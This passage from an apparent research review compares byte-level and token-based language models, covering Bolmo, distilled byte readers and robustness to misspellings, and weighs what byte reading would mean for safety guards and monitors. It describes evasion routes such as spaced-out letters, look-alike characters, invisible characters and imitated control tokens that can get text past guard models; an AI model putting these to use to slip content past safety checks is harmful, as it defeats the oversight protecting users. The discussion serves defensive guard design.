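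This design keeps some of the old tokenizer. Minixhofer and colleagues trained the grouping step to split text where a subword tokenizer would, and the two agree at more than 99% of bytes. A misspelled word may therefore still reach the large network in fragments. Bolmo also adds a second vector to each byte's vector, based on the longest old token that ends at that byte. With the toy vocabulary, the tokens for the six letters of "lowest" would be "l", "lo", "low", "e", "es" and "est". For "lowist", the last three would be "i", "s" and "t", so changing one byte would alter three of the six input vectors. The second vector is optional, since a larger first network can usually replace it.

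### Converting a token model

Training a byte-level model from scratch is expensive, so Minixhofer and colleagues converted Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They first froze its large network and trained only the new parts around it, until these behaved much like the old tokenizer and embedding matrix. Then they trained the whole model on text equivalent to 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of what a typical training run uses. For comparison, they gave the original Olmo 3 the same amount of extra training on the same text.

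| Tasks | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3, extra training | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 56.0 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| Code | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Other multiple choice | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |

Bolmo beat the original by 19 points on character tasks, but 15 of those points came from the extra training. About 0.04% of the training text consisted of exercises such as reversing words and swapping letters, and the researchers observed that byte-level models didn't otherwise pick up these skills in such a short training run. As with the spelling bee embeddings, access to the letters did not guarantee that a model could use them. Three earlier byte-level models of similar size scored between 47 and 49, below the original Olmo 3.

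The extra training also explains most of Bolmo's losses elsewhere. Its mathematics score fell by more than 6 points, but Olmo 3 lost 5.5 points after the same training without any change to its tokenizer. Bolmo generates about 125 bytes per second, compared with 150 for Olmo 3. Grouping more bytes together makes it faster, and it overtakes Olmo 3 at about 6.6 bytes per group.

### Practice on damaged text

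None of Bolmo's tests involved misspelled text. Earlier evidence on misspellings was mixed. The model with ByT5's byte tokenizer was only slightly more robust than average in Altıntaş and colleagues' comparison, but the character-level model CANINE clearly outperformed the subword models in Tao and colleagues' experiment.

Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*. They trained a byte-reading copy of Llama-3.2-3B to imitate the original, then asked both models to choose the most sensible of four endings to a short passage. They altered the text in five ways and tested the models before and after ten rounds of training on altered examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

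| Text | Token model, before | Token model, after | Byte reader, before | Byte reader, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 73.8 | 71.9 | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| Spaces between letters | 46.6 | 46.6 | 48.8 | 56.1 |
| Missing characters | 52.0 | 59.3 | 52.3 | 58.3 |
| Random capitals | 53.8 | 57.6 | 51.8 | 56.4 |
| Repeated characters | 49.1 | 58.6 | 48.7 | 56.4 |
| All capitals | 69.1 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 67.7 |
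| Average of the five | 54.1 | 57.2 | 53.3 | 59.0 |

Before the extra training, the byte reader was no better than the token model on disturbed text. A converted version of Qwen3-4B was slightly worse than its original. Reading bytes helped only after the extra training, and mainly when spaces separated the letters. On such text, the byte reader gained more than 7 points from training, while the token model did not improve. Baszta also had trouble with inserted spaces, so a byte reader trained this way could be useful in a monitor.

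After training, however, the token model did better on missing characters, random capitals and repeated characters. The byte reader still wrote its output in tokens. A version that both read and wrote bytes improved from 32.3% to 55.6% on spaced letters, but its average of 56.7% was slightly below the token model's.

Bao and colleagues seem to go too far in calling the token model's failure on spaced letters a "hard bottleneck" caused by its fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer can represent each letter, so the words are still in the model's input, and Zheng and colleagues found that some models read text quite well one character at a time. The result does show that ten rounds of practice weren't enough for this model.

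The way the byte reader groups bytes explains some of its trouble with disturbed text. Bao and colleagues found that it nearly always ended a group just before a space. When text had a space after every letter, each letter became its own group, much as a tokenizer would have split it. When spaces were missing, the model lacked its usual cue for ending a group. They also tried penalizing boundaries at spaces. This narrowed the accuracy gap between ordinary and disturbed text from 19.6 points to 14.5, but only because accuracy fell more on ordinary text, from 72.9% to 58.5%, than on disturbed text.

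Better grouping might help. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) trained an adaptive model by starting with small groups and gradually increasing their target size. In one example, a model with a fixed target cut "checking" after "ch", while the adaptive model kept the word whole. On the same five disturbances, the adaptive model averaged 31.6%, the fixed one 30.8% and a token model of similar size 27.7%.

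Guessing would score 25%, so none of these models did well on the disturbed text. On undisturbed text, the adaptive model scored 54.9% and the token model 49.0%. Disturbance therefore removed 78% of the adaptive model's advantage over guessing and 89% of the token model's. The largest models in the study had only about 1.5 billion parameters, and in a smaller version adaptive grouping made almost no difference.

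### What tokens contribute

The leading models still use tokens, even if bytes keep more detail. To find out why, Gigant and colleagues added the properties of subword tokens, one at a time, to a byte-level model with 1.7 billion parameters.

The amount of text mattered a lot. Because tokens are longer than bytes, a token model reads about four times as much text for the same computation. The researchers imitated this in a byte model by adding together the vectors of every four neighbouring bytes for the first 50,000 training steps. After they switched to single bytes, the model soon overtook one that had read single bytes throughout, and it stayed ahead.

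Knowing where tokens begin and end also helped the model. The end of a token reveals something about the next bytes, because a tokenizer splits "flower" differently depending on the letters that follow. Marking where tokens begin reveals nothing about later bytes, but it still helped, even after the model stopped receiving the marks. Gigant and colleagues suggest that the marks point the model towards meaningful units of language. Other properties, such as the larger embedding matrix, made little difference, and training the model to predict whole tokens made the model worse.

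The study covered only English, and most of the changes lasted for half of the training run. Still, it suggests why fragmentation is hard to avoid without making training less efficient. Training benefits from grouping letters into familiar chunks, but a misspelling disrupts those chunks, whether a tokenizer or the model forms them.

With enough computation, a model can manage without built-in groups. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch in *Byte Language Models* (October 2026). Byte-level models predicted text better than token models with the same number of parameters, but worse than token models given the same amount of training computation. Much of the byte models' advantage seems to come from the extra computation, because token models nearly caught up when they passed each text through their layers four times. But on word-manipulation tasks,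 byte models of every size scored above 99%, compared with 70% to 81% for token models.

Wang and colleagues also found that a byte-level model had learned to group bytes on its own. When it copied a string of English words without spaces, its middle layers attended mainly to earlier positions near the ends of words. The team didn't test whether typos disrupt this grouping.

The largest model converted to bytes doesn't group them in advance. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, November 2026) reports cutting the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384, made up of the 256 bytes plus special and reserved symbols. The model was then trained further, partly on dictionary entries. On English character tasks, its score without step-by-step reasoning rose from 75.2% to 84.0%. With reasoning, the byte version scored 91.2% and the token version 89.4%. The gain was larger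 without reasoning, so bytes may matter most for guards that give a verdict without reasoning first, such as the streaming Qwen3Guard. Some of the gain may have come from the extra training, which the token version didn't receive.

Even with every letter in its input, the byte model got more than half of the questions about inserting letters wrong. It also lost some knowledge. Its score on identifying which of four Chinese characters sounded the same as a given one fell from 96.5% to 57.5%. Zhang and colleagues think the model hadn't fully recovered its earlier knowledge of the characters, which usually take three bytes each. Scores on several general tests fell by 4 to 6 points, while others barely changed.

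The byte version wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed. This would hardly slow a guard that returns only a short label, but the guard has to read everything the main model reads. On a text of about 64,000 bytes, the byte version took 6.5 times as long as the original to begin its answer.

### What bytes leave unchanged

A byte-level model receives different bytes for the Latin "a" and its Cyrillic look-alike. It has to learn from examples that they look the same, just as a token model does, or rely on a program that compares characters using the Unicode Consortium's Standard 39. Invisible characters also reach the model as ordinary bytes, and it has to learn which ones belong in a Persian word and which are suspicious.

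Having a monitor read bytes instead of tokens would rarely recover lost information, because most current tokenizers can already represent any text. It also wouldn't restore a footer that an extractor dropped, or reveal that the café owner's choice of wording is a code.

A byte-level chat model still needs control tokens. Zhang and colleagues kept 35 named special symbols for this and similar purposes. Developers would have to check separately whether users can imitate such symbols.

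Reading bytes also doesn't widen the range of requests that safety training covers. The requests that got past all the guards in Karne's study were in ordinary English. A model converted to read bytes may even keep the gaps in the original model's training. Minixhofer and colleagues took the changes that instruction training had made to Olmo 3's large network and added them to Bolmo's. Without further training, Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the trained Olmo 3's. Refusals might carry over in the same way, along with their weaknesses, but the researchers didn't test this.

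A search of research papers from 2025 onward found no direct evidence on safety. It found no guard model that reads bytes and no safety test of a byte-level language model, although either may exist. The four guards compared in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), for example, are all based on token models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. As an older precedent, Google researchers described a character-level model in 2022 for Perspective, the company's classifier of toxic comments.

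Which model a company converts also matters. If it moved its chatbot to bytes but kept a token-based guard, the chatbot might learn to read spaced-out words that the guard still missed. Converting the guard first would avoid this and might give the two models different weaknesses. To learn whether the conversion was worth the slower reading, researchers would need to give the token version of the guard the same extra training, as Minixhofer and colleagues did with Olmo 3. They would also need to test both guards on harmless messages with the same odd spellings.
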